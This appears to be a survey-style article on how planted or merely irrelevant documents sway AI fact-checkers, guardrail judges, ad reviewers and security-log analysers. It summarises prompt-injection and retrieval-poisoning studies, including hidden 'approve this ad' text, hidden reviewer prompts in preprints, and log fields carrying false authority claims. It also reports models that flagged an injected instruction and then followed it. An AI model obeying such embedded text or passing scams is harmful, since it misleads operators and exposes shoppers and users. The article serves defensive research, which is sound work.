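RAGDefender treats close agreement as suspicious, while GLAD treats disagreement as suspicious, so an attacker who knows which filter is running can plan for it. Qazi and colleagues did not test such an attacker, and they call doing so the most pressing next step. They also generated all the false sentences with a single model, and another model's output might be harder to detect.

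GLAD treats the majority as genuine, so if false sentences outnumber true ones, it will tend to discard the true ones. It could also discard a correct report that contradicts many outdated ones. It also needs many passages to compare. A refund judge with only one delivery record and one reply from a courier can't use GLAD to determine which is the outlier.

### Whether more genuine evidence helps

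In the ADMIT tests with five retrieved passages, going from four false passages to five raised the average success rate by 15.5 points, compared with 3.1 and 5.0 points for the previous two steps. The fifth false passage could displace the only genuine one left among those retrieved, so even one genuine passage among five gives some protection.

Retrieving more genuine passages did not visibly reduce the effect of a false one. With one false passage planted, GPT-4o reversed its verdict on 37% of claims when the system retrieved five passages (about four of them genuine) and 38% when it retrieved ten (about nine genuine). A likely reason is that the extra passages rank lower and contain less information about the claim, so even accurate ones may not settle whether it is true.

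One proposed defence judges the claim separately against each retrieved passage and takes the majority verdict, so that genuine passages can outvote a few false ones. When Wu and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, the attack's success rate rose by an average of 21.3 points. They suggest that many genuine passages, read alone, led to a verdict of "not enough information", while each false passage led to a definite one. Grouping related passages before voting reduced the success rate but did not stop the attack.

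In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested whether question-answering agents that can keep searching will collect the missing evidence. The agents worked in four invented worlds, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites. Because the people and events were fictional, the agents could not rely on what they had learned in training. Several independent articles supported each true claim, and an agent could search and read for up to 100 rounds.

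When the researchers placed one false article at the top of the first search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. The agents rarely searched further when sources conflicted, and they remained highly confident in their wrong answers. A human comparison confirmed that the articles contained enough information to answer correctly, so the agents mostly failed to look for the genuine evidence or to weigh it against the false article.

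### Whether stronger reasoning helps

Writing out a chain of reasoning before answering gave models at most a modest advantage in ADMIT's tests. When five of the ten retrieved passages were false, the reasoning model o1-mini reversed its verdict 59% to 66% of the time and DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, 68% to 78%, compared with 59% to 82% for GPT-4o. All three models are now old.

In another experiment, reasoning made a model more easily misled by false evidence. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to rate their belief in false claims from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe), with and without fabricated evidence. The evidence raised the ratings by 93% on average. For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's rating rose from 1.94 to 3.91. Qwen-turbo was tested both with and without reasoning. Its ratings for those claims were almost the same in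 the two modes when it saw no evidence, at 2.03 and 2.09. When it saw the evidence, its rating was 4.05 with reasoning and 3.36 without.

Wan and colleagues think that reasoning models give more weight to a coherent argument than to their prior knowledge. This explanation fits the result, but it is based on one model run in two modes. The models also rated each claim alongside evidence fabricated to support it, so the experiment doesn't show how well they reason when genuine sources contradict false ones.

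The same team tested a defence in which a second model reads the evidence first and adds a warning about its apparent intent. The warnings lowered belief in the false claims by 8% to 41%, depending on the models. They worked best when GPT-4.1 wrote them, but GPT-4.1 had also fabricated the evidence, which may have made the deception easier for it to detect. When Qwen2.5-72B wrote the warnings, belief fell by an average of 11%. These figures are for false claims, and the warnings would be of little use if they made models equally doubtful about true ones.

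More elaborate procedures also give limited protection. He and colleagues tested two advanced fact-checkers, DEFAME and InFact, which break a claim into smaller questions and search for evidence on each. At the highest rate of poisoning in the main comparison, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 57% of the time against a simple fact-checker but only 42% and 45% of the time against these two. Fact2Fiction, an attack designed for such systems, raised the rates to 64% and 60%. The ADMIT attack succeeded 88% to 94% of the time when Wu and colleagues tried it on an agent that wrote its own searches.

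A model's existing knowledge seems to matter more. Wu and colleagues sorted a separate set of FEVER claims by how GPT-4o judged them without retrieval and with clean evidence. The attack succeeded 52% of the time when both verdicts were correct, 75% when one was "supported" and the other "refuted", and 98% when both were "not enough information". The last group is a little different because the attack only had to supply a verdict where the model had none. The pattern still matches the behavior of the security agents in the previous section, which rejected false claims about familiar software and accepted those they could not check.

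In their survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) conclude that improving the underlying model is not enough. Among other measures, they recommend retrieval that takes account of where evidence came from. Human fact-checkers routinely consider who published a report and when. Real fact-checking systems can also use a passage's source, publisher and date, but the ADMIT tests left these signals out, which Wu and colleagues list as a limitation of their study.

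## Harmless documents that change a guardrail's verdict

When She and colleagues added ordinary Wikipedia passages to what guardrail judges read, about one verdict in ten changed. Checking where a passage came from can help a fact-checker set aside a planted document, but it would not have helped here because none of the passages were planted.

The study first appeared in October 2025 as *RAG Makes Guardrails Unsafe?*. A revised and retitled version added a second search method and an analysis of how many of the changed verdicts were errors.

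### Five Wikipedia passages per query

She and her colleagues collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven public test sets. For each query, they used BM25, a search program that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, to retrieve five passages from a collection of 27,861,520 English Wikipedia passages, each at least 1,000 characters long.

Five models served as judges. Three were versions of Llama Guard, a family of Meta models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The other two, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, are general-purpose OpenAI models that anyone can download. The researchers turned them into judges by giving them the instructions written for Llama Guard.

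To test the models as input judges, the researchers had each one label the bare query x and then x′, the query combined with its five passages. To test them as output judges, the researchers first had eight language models answer the combined texts, excluding any too long for a particular model. This produced 54,179 answers. Each judge labelled every answer y twice, once next to the bare query and once next to the combined text. The answer was identical both times, so only the passages could account for a different verdict.

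A flip is a case where the two verdicts differ. For an input judge g:

flip rate = (number of queries where g(x) ≠ g(x′)) / (number of queries)

For an output judge, the flip rate compares g(x, y) with g(x′, y). Calculating it doesn't require correct labels, which is useful when there are 54,179 unlabelled answers. But the flip rate doesn't measure accuracy, since a judge that called everything safe would have a flip rate of zero.

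The researchers therefore also counted negative flips, in which a correct verdict becomes a wrong one:

negative flip ratio = (number of negative flips) / (number of flips)

All 6,795 queries were harmful, so an input flip from "unsafe" to "safe" is an error and a flip the other way is a correction. Classifying the output judges' flips required reading the answers, so the researchers labelled 150 flips by hand, 30 for each judge.

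### How many verdicts changed

The input judges changed their verdicts on 10.9% of queries on average, and 72% of those changes were negative. The output judges changed their verdicts on 8.4% of answers on average, and 64% of the hand-labelled changes were negative.

Llama Guard 4, the newest of the three Llama Guards, had the highest flip rate as an input judge, at about 24%. That is roughly 1,630 of the 6,795 queries. About 90% of the flips were negative, so the judge newly missed some 1,470 harmful queries and newly caught about 160:

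1,470 − 160 ≈ 1,300 more harmful queries missed

Harmless documents raised Llama Guard 4's false negative rate, the share of harmful queries it let through, by about 19 percentage points. The average rise across the five judges was 7.3 points, so Llama Guard 4 accounts for roughly half of the total increase. It also raises the average share of queries on which a judge changed its verdict, which is 10.9% across all five judges but about 8% without it. Even the most stable judge changed its verdict on about 3% of queries.

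A judge's stability on queries did not predict its stability on answers. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable judge on queries but the least stable on answers, where it flipped its verdict about 15% of the time. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable judge on queries but the most stable of the Llama Guards on answers. The flip rate also depended on which model had written the answers. Answers from Google's Gemma-7B caused the fewest flips in Llama Guard 2 and 4 and the most in GPT-oss-20B, and the researchers could not explain why.

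In the hand-labelled cases, 80% of the sampled output flips were negative for Llama Guard 4, but only 33% were for Llama Guard 3, so the passages corrected Llama Guard 3's verdicts more often than they made them wrong. These percentages are rough because there were 30 cases per judge.

### One passage, random passages and a different search

The researchers then varied the number of passages from one to ten. Adding one passage was enough to cause most of the flips. As an output judge, GPT-oss-20B flipped on 12.4% of answers with one passage and 15.5% with eight. The rates for the other output judges rose by only 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points with more passages.

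For Llama Guard 4 as an input judge, though, the flip rate alone doesn't show how much worse the verdicts became with more passages. One passage made its verdicts unstable, but only about 55% of the flips were negative, so errors and corrections nearly cancelled out. With ten passages, about 95% of the flips were negative, and missed queries rose sharply.

Random passages also caused flips. The researchers replaced the search results with five passages drawn at random from Wikipedia and repeated the draw five times for each query. The flip rate fell for four of the five output judges, by 1.4 to 2.6 points, perhaps because a judge can more easily ignore text on an unrelated subject. Among the input judges, the rate fell for Llama Guard 3 and both GPT-oss models but rose for Llama Guard 4 and, slightly, for Llama Guard 2.

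Replacing BM25 with Contriever, a search model that compares meanings rather than matching words, lowered the flip rate for every input judge and for four of the five output judges. Many flips remained, so BM25 was not the sole cause either. With Contriever, the proportion of errors among the flips fell for the GPT-oss input judges and rose for Llama Guard 2.

### A push towards "safe"

A judge also has to let harmless queries through. She and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,569 safe queries from two test sets designed to catch systems that refuse too much. The input judges flipped on about 14% of these, but only 33% of the flips were negative. In the rest, a judge that had wrongly flagged a harmless query now let it pass.

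The passages made input judges miss more harmful queries and wrongly flag fewer harmless ones, because verdicts moved from "unsafe" to "safe". This shift can happen without a judge getting any better at telling harmful queries from harmless ones. An operator who tests a judge only for false alarms could therefore conclude that the added documents had improved it.

She and her colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Judges may associate encyclopedia-style text with safe content, or they may default to "safe" when a longer input makes them less certain. They did not test either explanation.

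The evidence for this push comes mainly from input judges. The researchers labelled 50 more output flips from answers to safe queries, bringing the hand-labelled total to 200. Of those 200, 46.5% went from "safe" to "unsafe", so the output judges moved in both directions almost equally often, but 63.5% were negative. The passages seem to have made the output judges less reliable but not much more lenient.

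### More reasoning and a revised prompt

She and her colleagues tried two general remedies. One was to have the GPT-oss models reason longer before giving a verdict. GPT-oss-120B's flip rate fell by about 0.5 points when it judged inputs and 1.5 points when it judged outputs. Its negative flip ratio for inputs also fell, by 15.6% on average, but most flips were still errors. GPT-oss-20B ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases, so the researchers left it out of the results.

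The other remedy was to revise the prompt to tell the judge that the user's message might contain retrieved passages and that it should ignore them. This lowered the flip rate for all five output judges and three of the five input judges. However, it raised the negative flip ratio for four of the five input judges, so it may not have made them safer. Suppose a judge flips on 10% of harmful queries and 70% of those flips are negative. It newly misses 7% of the queries and newly catches 3%, a net loss of 4%. If a new prompt cuts the flip rate to 9% but raises the negative share to 80%, the net loss grows to 5.4%, so the judge is less safe even though it flips less often.

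The prompt also relies on the judge to separate the passages from the query, although both arrive in a single message. An operator could avoid the whole problem by showing an input judge only the query.

### Should documents ever change the verdict?

A changed verdict isn't always an error, because the right verdict can depend on context. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, give the example of a system that searches legal statutes. Its operator might allow answers to legal questions that a general chatbot should refuse as unauthorized legal practice.

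She and her colleagues reply that they studied general-purpose guardrails, which should judge whether the request or the answer is harmful, not whether the documents around it are. The random passages support their position, since a passage chosen by chance can't contain a good reason to change a verdict. The negative flips also support it, because 72% of the flips on harmful queries were errors, and most should have been corrections if the passages had supplied useful information.

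The objection is stronger for output judges. The answering models had written their answers from the same passages, so seeing the passages gave a judge more information about what an answer meant. This might explain why most of Llama Guard 3's sampled flips were corrections. But 64% of the sampled flips across all five judges were errors, so the extra information did not help overall.

The right context can improve a verdict. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges on 194 English prompts that used slang or mentioned events from after July 2024. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. A judge that never changed its verdict would have a perfect flip rate but would not benefit from such explanations.

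The same study found that although harmless text could change the judges' verdicts, changes to the safety policy affected them too little. The researchers rewrote the policy in ways that should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts on a multilingual set of prompts, but the judges changed only about 5%. When the researchers replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and kept the definitions the same, the judges responded more than twice as much. The judges had apparently learned a meaning of "safe" during training and kept to it even when the written policy defined the word differently.

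When Alloula and colleagues gave the judges an explanation that belonged to a different prompt, the F1 scores did not drop noticeably. This seems to contradict She and colleagues, and both studies included Llama Guard 4 among their judges. Length may partly explain the difference, because the irrelevant explanations were short, while She and colleagues usually added five long passages. The studies also used different measures, and an F1 score can stay steady when new errors and corrections cancel out.

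### Tests of newer guardrails

She and her colleagues tested only five models, none newer than 2025. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) ran a similar test on 15 guardrail set-ups in *LongGuard*. They placed a short safe or unsafe text inside harmless Wikipedia material and measured how often each guardrail still labelled it correctly. The total length ranged from 256 to 32,768 words. Five of the passages from the earlier study would total at least about 800 words, so the 1,024-word results are the closest comparison.

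| Guardrail | Unsafe texts caught at 256 words | At 1,024 words | At 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 38% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56% | 25% | 7% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 83% | 78% | 32% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict setting) | 88% | 85% | 33% |
| PolyGuard | 92% | 89% | 50% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 84% | 82% | 69% |
| Average of all 15 set-ups | 73% | 61% | 23% |

Llama Guard 4 caught fewer than half as many unsafe texts at 1,024 words as at 256. Several other guardrails lost only a few points, including YuFeng-XGuard (2026) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. The 24% flip rate for Llama Guard 4 is therefore a poor guide to how five passages would affect other guardrails. The drops may slightly understate the effect of harmless filler, because even the 256-word inputs usually contained some. At 32,768 words, every guardrail in the table performed much worse except gpt-oss-safeguard,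 which lost 15 points.

The proportion of safe texts labelled correctly fell by an average of only 1.3 percentage points between the shortest and longest inputs. For Llama Guard 4, it rose from 93% to 99%. The harmless filler mostly made guardrails miss unsafe text. She and colleagues saw the same shift towards "safe" verdicts in input judges.

To investigate the cause, Chen and colleagues ran a control test in which they repeated the unsafe text until it filled the whole input, so the input grew longer but the unsafe share stayed the same. From the shortest to the longest input, the proportion caught fell by 18 points in this test, compared with 51 points when the filler was harmless. Length therefore explains part of the loss, but most of it comes from dilution, where the unsafe text makes up a smaller share of what the judge reads. Measurements inside six of the models also found that,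 as the harmless text grew, the models gave less weight to the unsafe part when they produced a verdict.

The two studies differ on whether related text does more harm than random text. Chen et al. found that filler on the same subject as the unsafe text did slightly less harm than random filler, by 1.7 to 4.5 points. They think related text keeps the dangerous subject in view. She et al. found that related passages caused more flips in most output judges. Both findings may hold, since a flip rate counts changes in both directions, while Chen et al. counted only unsafe texts that the guardrail missed.

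If dilution is the problem, an operator can split the input into smaller pieces, have the judge check each one, and block the whole input if the judge flags any piece. Chen and colleagues tried this on six guardrails, choosing piece sizes based on the input's length and type. Scores across five test sets rose by an average of 22 points. The gains were large for the weakest guardrails and close to zero for PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, which had less to recover. Checking the pieces separately takes more computing.

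Splitting the input works when the judge has to find harmful text that could be anywhere in it. It would not suit the refund judge, which has to compare the request, the delivery date and the 30-day rule. If these ended up in different pieces, the judge could not apply the rule.

Most of the models in this test are small, with 4 to 20 billion parameters. Alloula and colleagues included larger commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but tested them only with short explanations. Neither study measured how models that large judge a query surrounded by several long passages.

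### The main model can become less safe too

The documents also reach the model that answers the user. An and colleagues asked eleven language models 5,592 harmful questions, first alone and then with five Wikipedia passages per question. Eight of the models gave unsafe answers much more often with the passages. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

Harmful passages explain only a small part of this. In 94.7% of cases, none of the five passages contained a harmful answer, yet Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers in 7.9% of those cases. An and colleagues read a sample of the answers and found that models sometimes used harmless information for a harmful purpose, and sometimes added dangerous knowledge from their own training despite instructions in the prompt to use only the passages. The researchers suspect that safety training, which mostly uses questions without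 documents, carries over poorly to summarizing sources.

Later studies support the general finding, with some exceptions. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) reports that a single retrieved document is enough to change an agent's safety behaviour and that more accurate retrieval does not prevent the decline. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found that even web pages warning against a harmful act raised compliance with harmful requests by an average of 25%.

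Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, found less support for the claim that safe documents cause unsafe answers. They gave five open models 346 harmful questions with different kinds of Wikipedia articles. All five models gave unsafe answers most often when an article contained the requested information. When the articles covered the same subject but did not contain the answer, the rate of unsafe answers rose clearly above the level without documents only for Qwen-2.5-7B, and stayed near or below that level for the other four. Answers were safest with random articles, partly because the models replied that the articles did not contain the information.

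For the models that are affected, the same passages could lead the main model to answer a harmful query it would normally refuse and make the judge more likely to pass that answer. If both read the same documents, operators have less reason to assume that the judge will catch what the main model misses, which is often why they add one. She and colleagues tested judges, and An and colleagues tested answering models, but neither group counted how often both failed on the same query.

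## Hidden instructions aimed at automated reviewers

The Wikipedia passages in those experiments changed verdicts by accident, but a web page described in *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) was meant to change one. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published the paper and had first reported the page in December 2025. The page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It also contained text, hidden from visitors, that told an AI system reviewing advertisements to approve this one.

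Unit 42 counted 24 separate attempts of this kind on the page. Part of the hidden text was a false claim that the advertisement had already passed checks, rather than a command.

The evidence shows only an attempt, although the report's heading calls the case a "bypass". Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such text got past a deployed AI ad reviewer, and it does not name a platform that checked this advertisement. The page does show that a scammer expected an AI reviewer to read it and thought the attempt worthwhile.

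### When the item under review comes from the attacker

Most indirect prompt injections target an assistant working for someone else. The attacker can't be sure that the assistant will find the planted text or that it will have a tool worth misusing, such as access to email or payments.

An automated ad reviewer is an easier target for two reasons. It has to read the advertisement, so the hidden text doesn't need to outrank millions of other documents as it would in a retrieval system. The attack also works even if the reviewer has no tools, because the attacker only wants the verdict "approved". The attack harms shoppers who later see the advertisement but never use the AI system themselves.

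The operator also has fewer ways to keep the text out. A shop can stop showing help pages to its refund judge, but an ad platform can't review an advertisement without showing it to the reviewer. Security software that reads logs has a similar problem if an attacker wrote some of the entries.

A reviewer that notices a hidden instruction can reject the item, while an assistant still has to finish the user's task. Rejection makes sense for ads because an honest advertiser has little reason to hide orders to an AI system. Rejecting every item that contains such instructions would work less well for articles, because some discuss prompt injection and quote examples. Unit 42's report even opens with a notice telling AI agents not to follow the commands it discusses, which is itself an instruction to AI systems.

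### How common such text is on the web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions to AI systems. The addresses made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers looked for 3,963 known phrases, then checked the matches, partly by hand, to remove tutorials, news reports and other harmless mentions. They confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The pages belonged to 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate websites).

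Two search engines for internet-connected machines supplied another 3,312 instructions, for a total of 15,387. The researchers sorted these by apparent aim:

| Apparent aim | Instructions | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 27% |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | 20% |
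| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Extracting secrets | 13 | 0.1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one instruction can have several aims. Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption, promotion and the extraction of secrets as offensive. Between 58% and 68% of the instructions were offensive, depending on how much these three aims overlap. But 8,469 of them were meant to corrupt the system's output, typically with random strings or endless repetition, which is usually more of a nuisance than a danger. The study has no category for jokes, so it is unclear how many of these were pranks.

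Few of the instructions were clearly aimed at a system that decides whether to accept something. The closest to the advertisement case were 48 (0.3%) that promoted job candidates to hiring software. Another 502 were meant to get positive reviews, but mainly from search and customer-support systems that describe a business to the public.

Google also scanned Common Crawl, whose monthly editions each hold two to three billion pages, and published its findings in April 2026. It searched for known phrases, had its Gemini model classify the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. It found many harmless pranks, such as instructions to change an assistant's tone of voice, and some helpful guidance, such as requests to add context to a summary. Other sites used instructions to promote their own business or keep AI agents away. A smaller number of instructions were malicious attempts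 to steal data or delete files, mostly with crude methods that Google thought unlikely to work.

Google reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The figure is hard to interpret because Google gives no counts and no share for any category. A rise from 25 pages to 33 would also be 32%. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's findings with a report from the same week by the security company Forcepoint. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites, which suggests shared tools.

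Automated reviewers were a more common target in Unit 42's own figures. Attempts to get content past AI moderation made up 9.5% of the aims it recorded, behind irrelevant output at 28.6% and data destruction at 14.2%. Unit 42 took these percentages from its security monitoring and published them without totals. This monitoring probably covers more malicious sites than a general web archive, so the 9.5% is not a share of all hidden instructions on the web.

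None of these studies measured the submissions an ad reviewer receives. The figure of eight pages per million comes from an archive of mostly ordinary websites, whose owners want nothing from a reviewer. The share with hidden instructions could be much higher among ad submissions, because everyone who submits an ad wants approval. The two Common Crawl scans would also miss instructions in disguised wording, and pages that show the instructions only to certain AI systems.

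Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions worked. They had 13 models summarize pages containing 100 different instructions, with each page in four formats. The models followed the instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 3.9%, when the researchers reduced the page to plain text, and it was 1.1% when they kept the HTML. They explain that the HTML contains signs that text is hidden, which are lost in plain text. An operator who converts a page to plain text before review may therefore remove the best evidence of tampering.

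In six runs, a model flagged the hidden instruction and then followed it anyway. An automated reviewer could fail in the same way, by including a warning in its explanation but still giving the verdict "approved". But these runs tested summarizing, and an attacker has much less to gain from a summary than from an approval.

### Hidden instructions in research papers

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that 17 research papers contained hidden text asking AI reviewers for favourable reviews. The papers were preprints, which authors post publicly before or during peer review, and the lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries. Unit 42 counts the episode among the low-impact or anecdotal cases that came before the advertisement. As with the advertisement, the hidden instructions were inside the item under review.

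One author, a professor at Waseda University in Japan, defended the practice as a check on reviewers who break the rules by having AI do their work. This defence is weak, because a request for praise serves the author without exposing such a reviewer.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) called such requests scientific misconduct. It had already banned reviewers from using language models to write their reviews, but ruled that the ban did not excuse the authors. It compared them to someone who offers a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to accept one. The organizers found a handful of cases among accepted papers. They did not withdraw the acceptances, because the conference was about a week away, but they reported the authors to the conference's oversight committee and board. ICML still allowed hidden text whose only purpose was to reveal that a reviewer used AI.

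Publishers already had different rules on AI in peer review. Elsevier barred reviewers from using it to assess papers, while Springer Nature allowed it for parts of the process. A ban reduces the number of AI reviewers that an author's hidden instructions can reach, but a reviewer who ignores the ban is also unlikely to check the paper for hidden text.

ICML's response relies on punishing the author, which can deter people who publish under their own names and need a good reputation. Punishment would do much less to deter the seller of the military glasses, who can open a new account under another name. An ad platform therefore depends more on whether its reviewer resists hidden instructions. Controlled studies, including *Too Easily Fooled?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2025), have found that text inside an item can change the verdict of a language model that grades it.

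### A stricter prompt for a search grader

An operator could respond by telling the judge to watch for foreign material. *Illusions of Relevance* (Tamber and Lin, 2025) measures the benefits and drawbacks of doing this with models that grade search results. These judges score a passage from 0 to 3 for a given query. A score of 3 means the passage is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer. A score of 2 means it has some answer, which may be unclear or buried among other material.

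Tamber and Lin inserted unrelated sentences, some chosen at random and some potentially hateful, into relevant passages. The sentences contained no instructions, so this experiment tests whether a judge penalizes material that doesn't belong, not whether it obeys commands. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, graded the passages first with a standard prompt and then with a defensive one. The defensive prompt included instructions to give a 0 to passages with harmful, irrelevant content and never to give a 3 to passages with completely unrelated content.

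They also measured how closely the judge agreed with human graders on ordinary passages:

mean absolute error = average of |judge's score − human score|

The results for two standard test sets were:

| Test set | Prompt | Random insertions scored 3 | Hateful insertions scored 3 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Standard | 42.5% | 24.0% | 0.563 |
| 2019 | Defensive | 9.8% | 0.9% | 0.637 |
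| 2020 | Standard | 42.2% | 23.7% | 0.461 |
| 2020 | Defensive | 11.1% | 1.2% | 0.564 |

The defensive prompt cut the share of perfect scores for random insertions by about three quarters, but it also raised the error against human graders by 13% on one test set and 22% on the other. Tamber and Lin don't identify the cause of the increase. One possibility is that ordinary web passages often contain a stray sentence that human graders overlook but a judge given this prompt marks down.

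About 90% of the passages with random insertions still scored 2 or 3 under the defensive prompt. Tamber and Lin treat this as a sign that the attack remains effective, but by the scale's definition, a 2 is a reasonable score for a good passage with an irrelevant sentence in it. Whether a 2 counts as a failure depends on how the operator uses the scores. A search engine that shows every passage scoring 2 or more would still show users the inserted sentence.

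GPT-4o, the stronger model, was more vulnerable here than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. With one random sentence inserted, GPT-4o gave a perfect score to between 31% and 53% of the passages, depending on the sentence's position, while Llama 3.1 8B did so for 18% to 25%.

A separate filter, which Tamber and Lin trained on examples with hateful insertions, had a similar trade-off. It caught nearly all hateful insertions in most of their collections, but it missed 12% to 26% of random insertions and wrongly flagged 13% of the clean passages in a collection of informal finance posts.

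An ad platform that makes its reviewer more suspicious should expect some loss of this kind, because honest advertisements also contain odd phrases and leftover text. The loss could be quite different in size for advertisements, so the platform would have to measure it on its own cases, including honest advertisements as well as hostile ones.

### Whether newer models resist

Since GPT-4o's release, developers have trained their models to resist injected instructions. Unit 42 mentions two methods. One teaches a model to rank instructions by their source, so that the operator's instructions outrank text on a web page. The other trains it on examples of attacks.

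Defences against prompt injection have improved a great deal. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports figures from the system card, a document of test results, that Anthropic published with its 2026 model Claude Opus 5. Attacks on browser agents built on Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8 and 2.6% against Mythos 5, which Anthropic had described in June 2026 as the best performer so far on a Gray Swan benchmark.

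Zero successes in 129 scenarios doesn't establish a true rate of zero. A common rule of thumb puts the upper limit, with 95% confidence, at 3 divided by the number of trials:

3 / 129 ≈ 2.3%

That limit also assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test.

Whether an attack succeeds depends heavily on the setting and on how many attempts the attacker gets. According to VentureBeat, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reports that an attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, attacks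 typed directly into the chat rarely worked, while attacks that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often.

Repeated attempts matter for reviewers because a rejected advertiser can change the text and resubmit it. If Opus 5's rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts also held for ad review, about 200 of 10,000 hostile advertisers would get a scam approved with 15 attempts each. A platform could reduce that number by limiting resubmissions or by having a person review accounts that are repeatedly rejected.

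The rate might not hold for ad review, though. These tests mostly measure agents, which fail when they abandon the user's task and do something harmful. A reviewer that follows a hidden instruction still does its task and returns an ordinary verdict, so its failure is harder to notice. In the fact-checking study by Wang and colleagues, embedded instructions often misled GPT-5.4. That model is only slightly older than GPT-5.6, which suggests that good results for agents may not carry over to judging. But GPT-5.4 and Opus 5 come from different developers, and a direct comparison would need to test the same models as agents and as judges.

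Cost is another reason for caution, because a platform that checks millions of items may prefer a small, cheap model to the newest large one. In the summarizing tests by Khodayari and colleagues, small models followed the hidden instruction in 4.2% of runs and commercial models in 0.6%. With plain text, the rate for small models was 8%. Many of the guardrail judges in the earlier experiments were also small.

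OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it isn't a technical problem that one solves and moves on from. Better resistance to commands also wouldn't protect a reviewer from the glasses advertisement's false claim about earlier checks, because that claim contained no command. As with other false evidence, the reviewer could reject it only by finding out whether those checks had taken place.

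## False tool results, logs and pipeline data

A reviewer might read a log or query a database through a tool to find out whether the glasses advertisement had really passed earlier checks. These sources can be false for two reasons, even though they seem safer than the advertisement because the platform's own software produces them.

In the first case, called carried data, the pipeline (the software that collects data and delivers it to the judge) works as designed and delivers text that an outsider wrote. Suppose a stranger posts a false remark on a parcel's public tracking page. The tracking service passes it on word for word, and the refund judge reads it.

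The second case is altered data, where the pipeline changes data that was accurate. The courier's database holds the right delivery date, but a program in the pipeline gives the judge a different date because the program is faulty or an attacker has broken into it.

Comparing the judge's copy with the original exposes altered data but not carried data, which is the same in both. A digital signature has the same limit. To deal with carried data, the operator has to know which fields outsiders can write to.

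### Attackers' text in security logs

When someone visits a website, the server typically logs the address requested, the browser name and any username typed, all of which the visitor chooses. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) points out that cloud storage works the same way. The provider correctly records file names and browser names exactly as the client sent them, so an attacker's words reach every system that reads the log.

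*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tests one of those systems, a language model that sorts security alerts. The attacker can send traffic to a company's public services but has no password, no access to the internal network and no way to change stored log entries. The attacker knows that a language model reads the logs but doesn't know the model's instructions. The model has no tools, so the attacker can only gain a reassuring output.

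For each test condition, the researchers generated 200 log entries, of which 120 recorded attacks and 80 were harmless. They added text to each attack entry, in a field that an attacker would control. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, then did one of three jobs: label the entry, summarize it or recommend a response. Four kinds of added text, four levels of defence and three jobs made 48 conditions.

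Two kinds of text failed almost completely. Direct commands to disregard earlier instructions never got an attack labelled benign, and text formatted to look encoded had no effect on any job. These cases also serve as a control. GPT-4o-mini could recognize the attacks even when the entry contained extra text, so the successes must come from what the other texts said.

Of the two successful kinds, one falsely claimed authority and the other imitated the structure of the log or an analyst's notes. The table shows how often each worked.

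| Job and kind of text | No defence | Fields marked as data | Marking and keyword filter | Marking and fixed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label, imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
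| Recommendation, imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

The first defence put tags around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The second also removed suspicious phrases. The third kept the tags but limited the output to a few fixed options.

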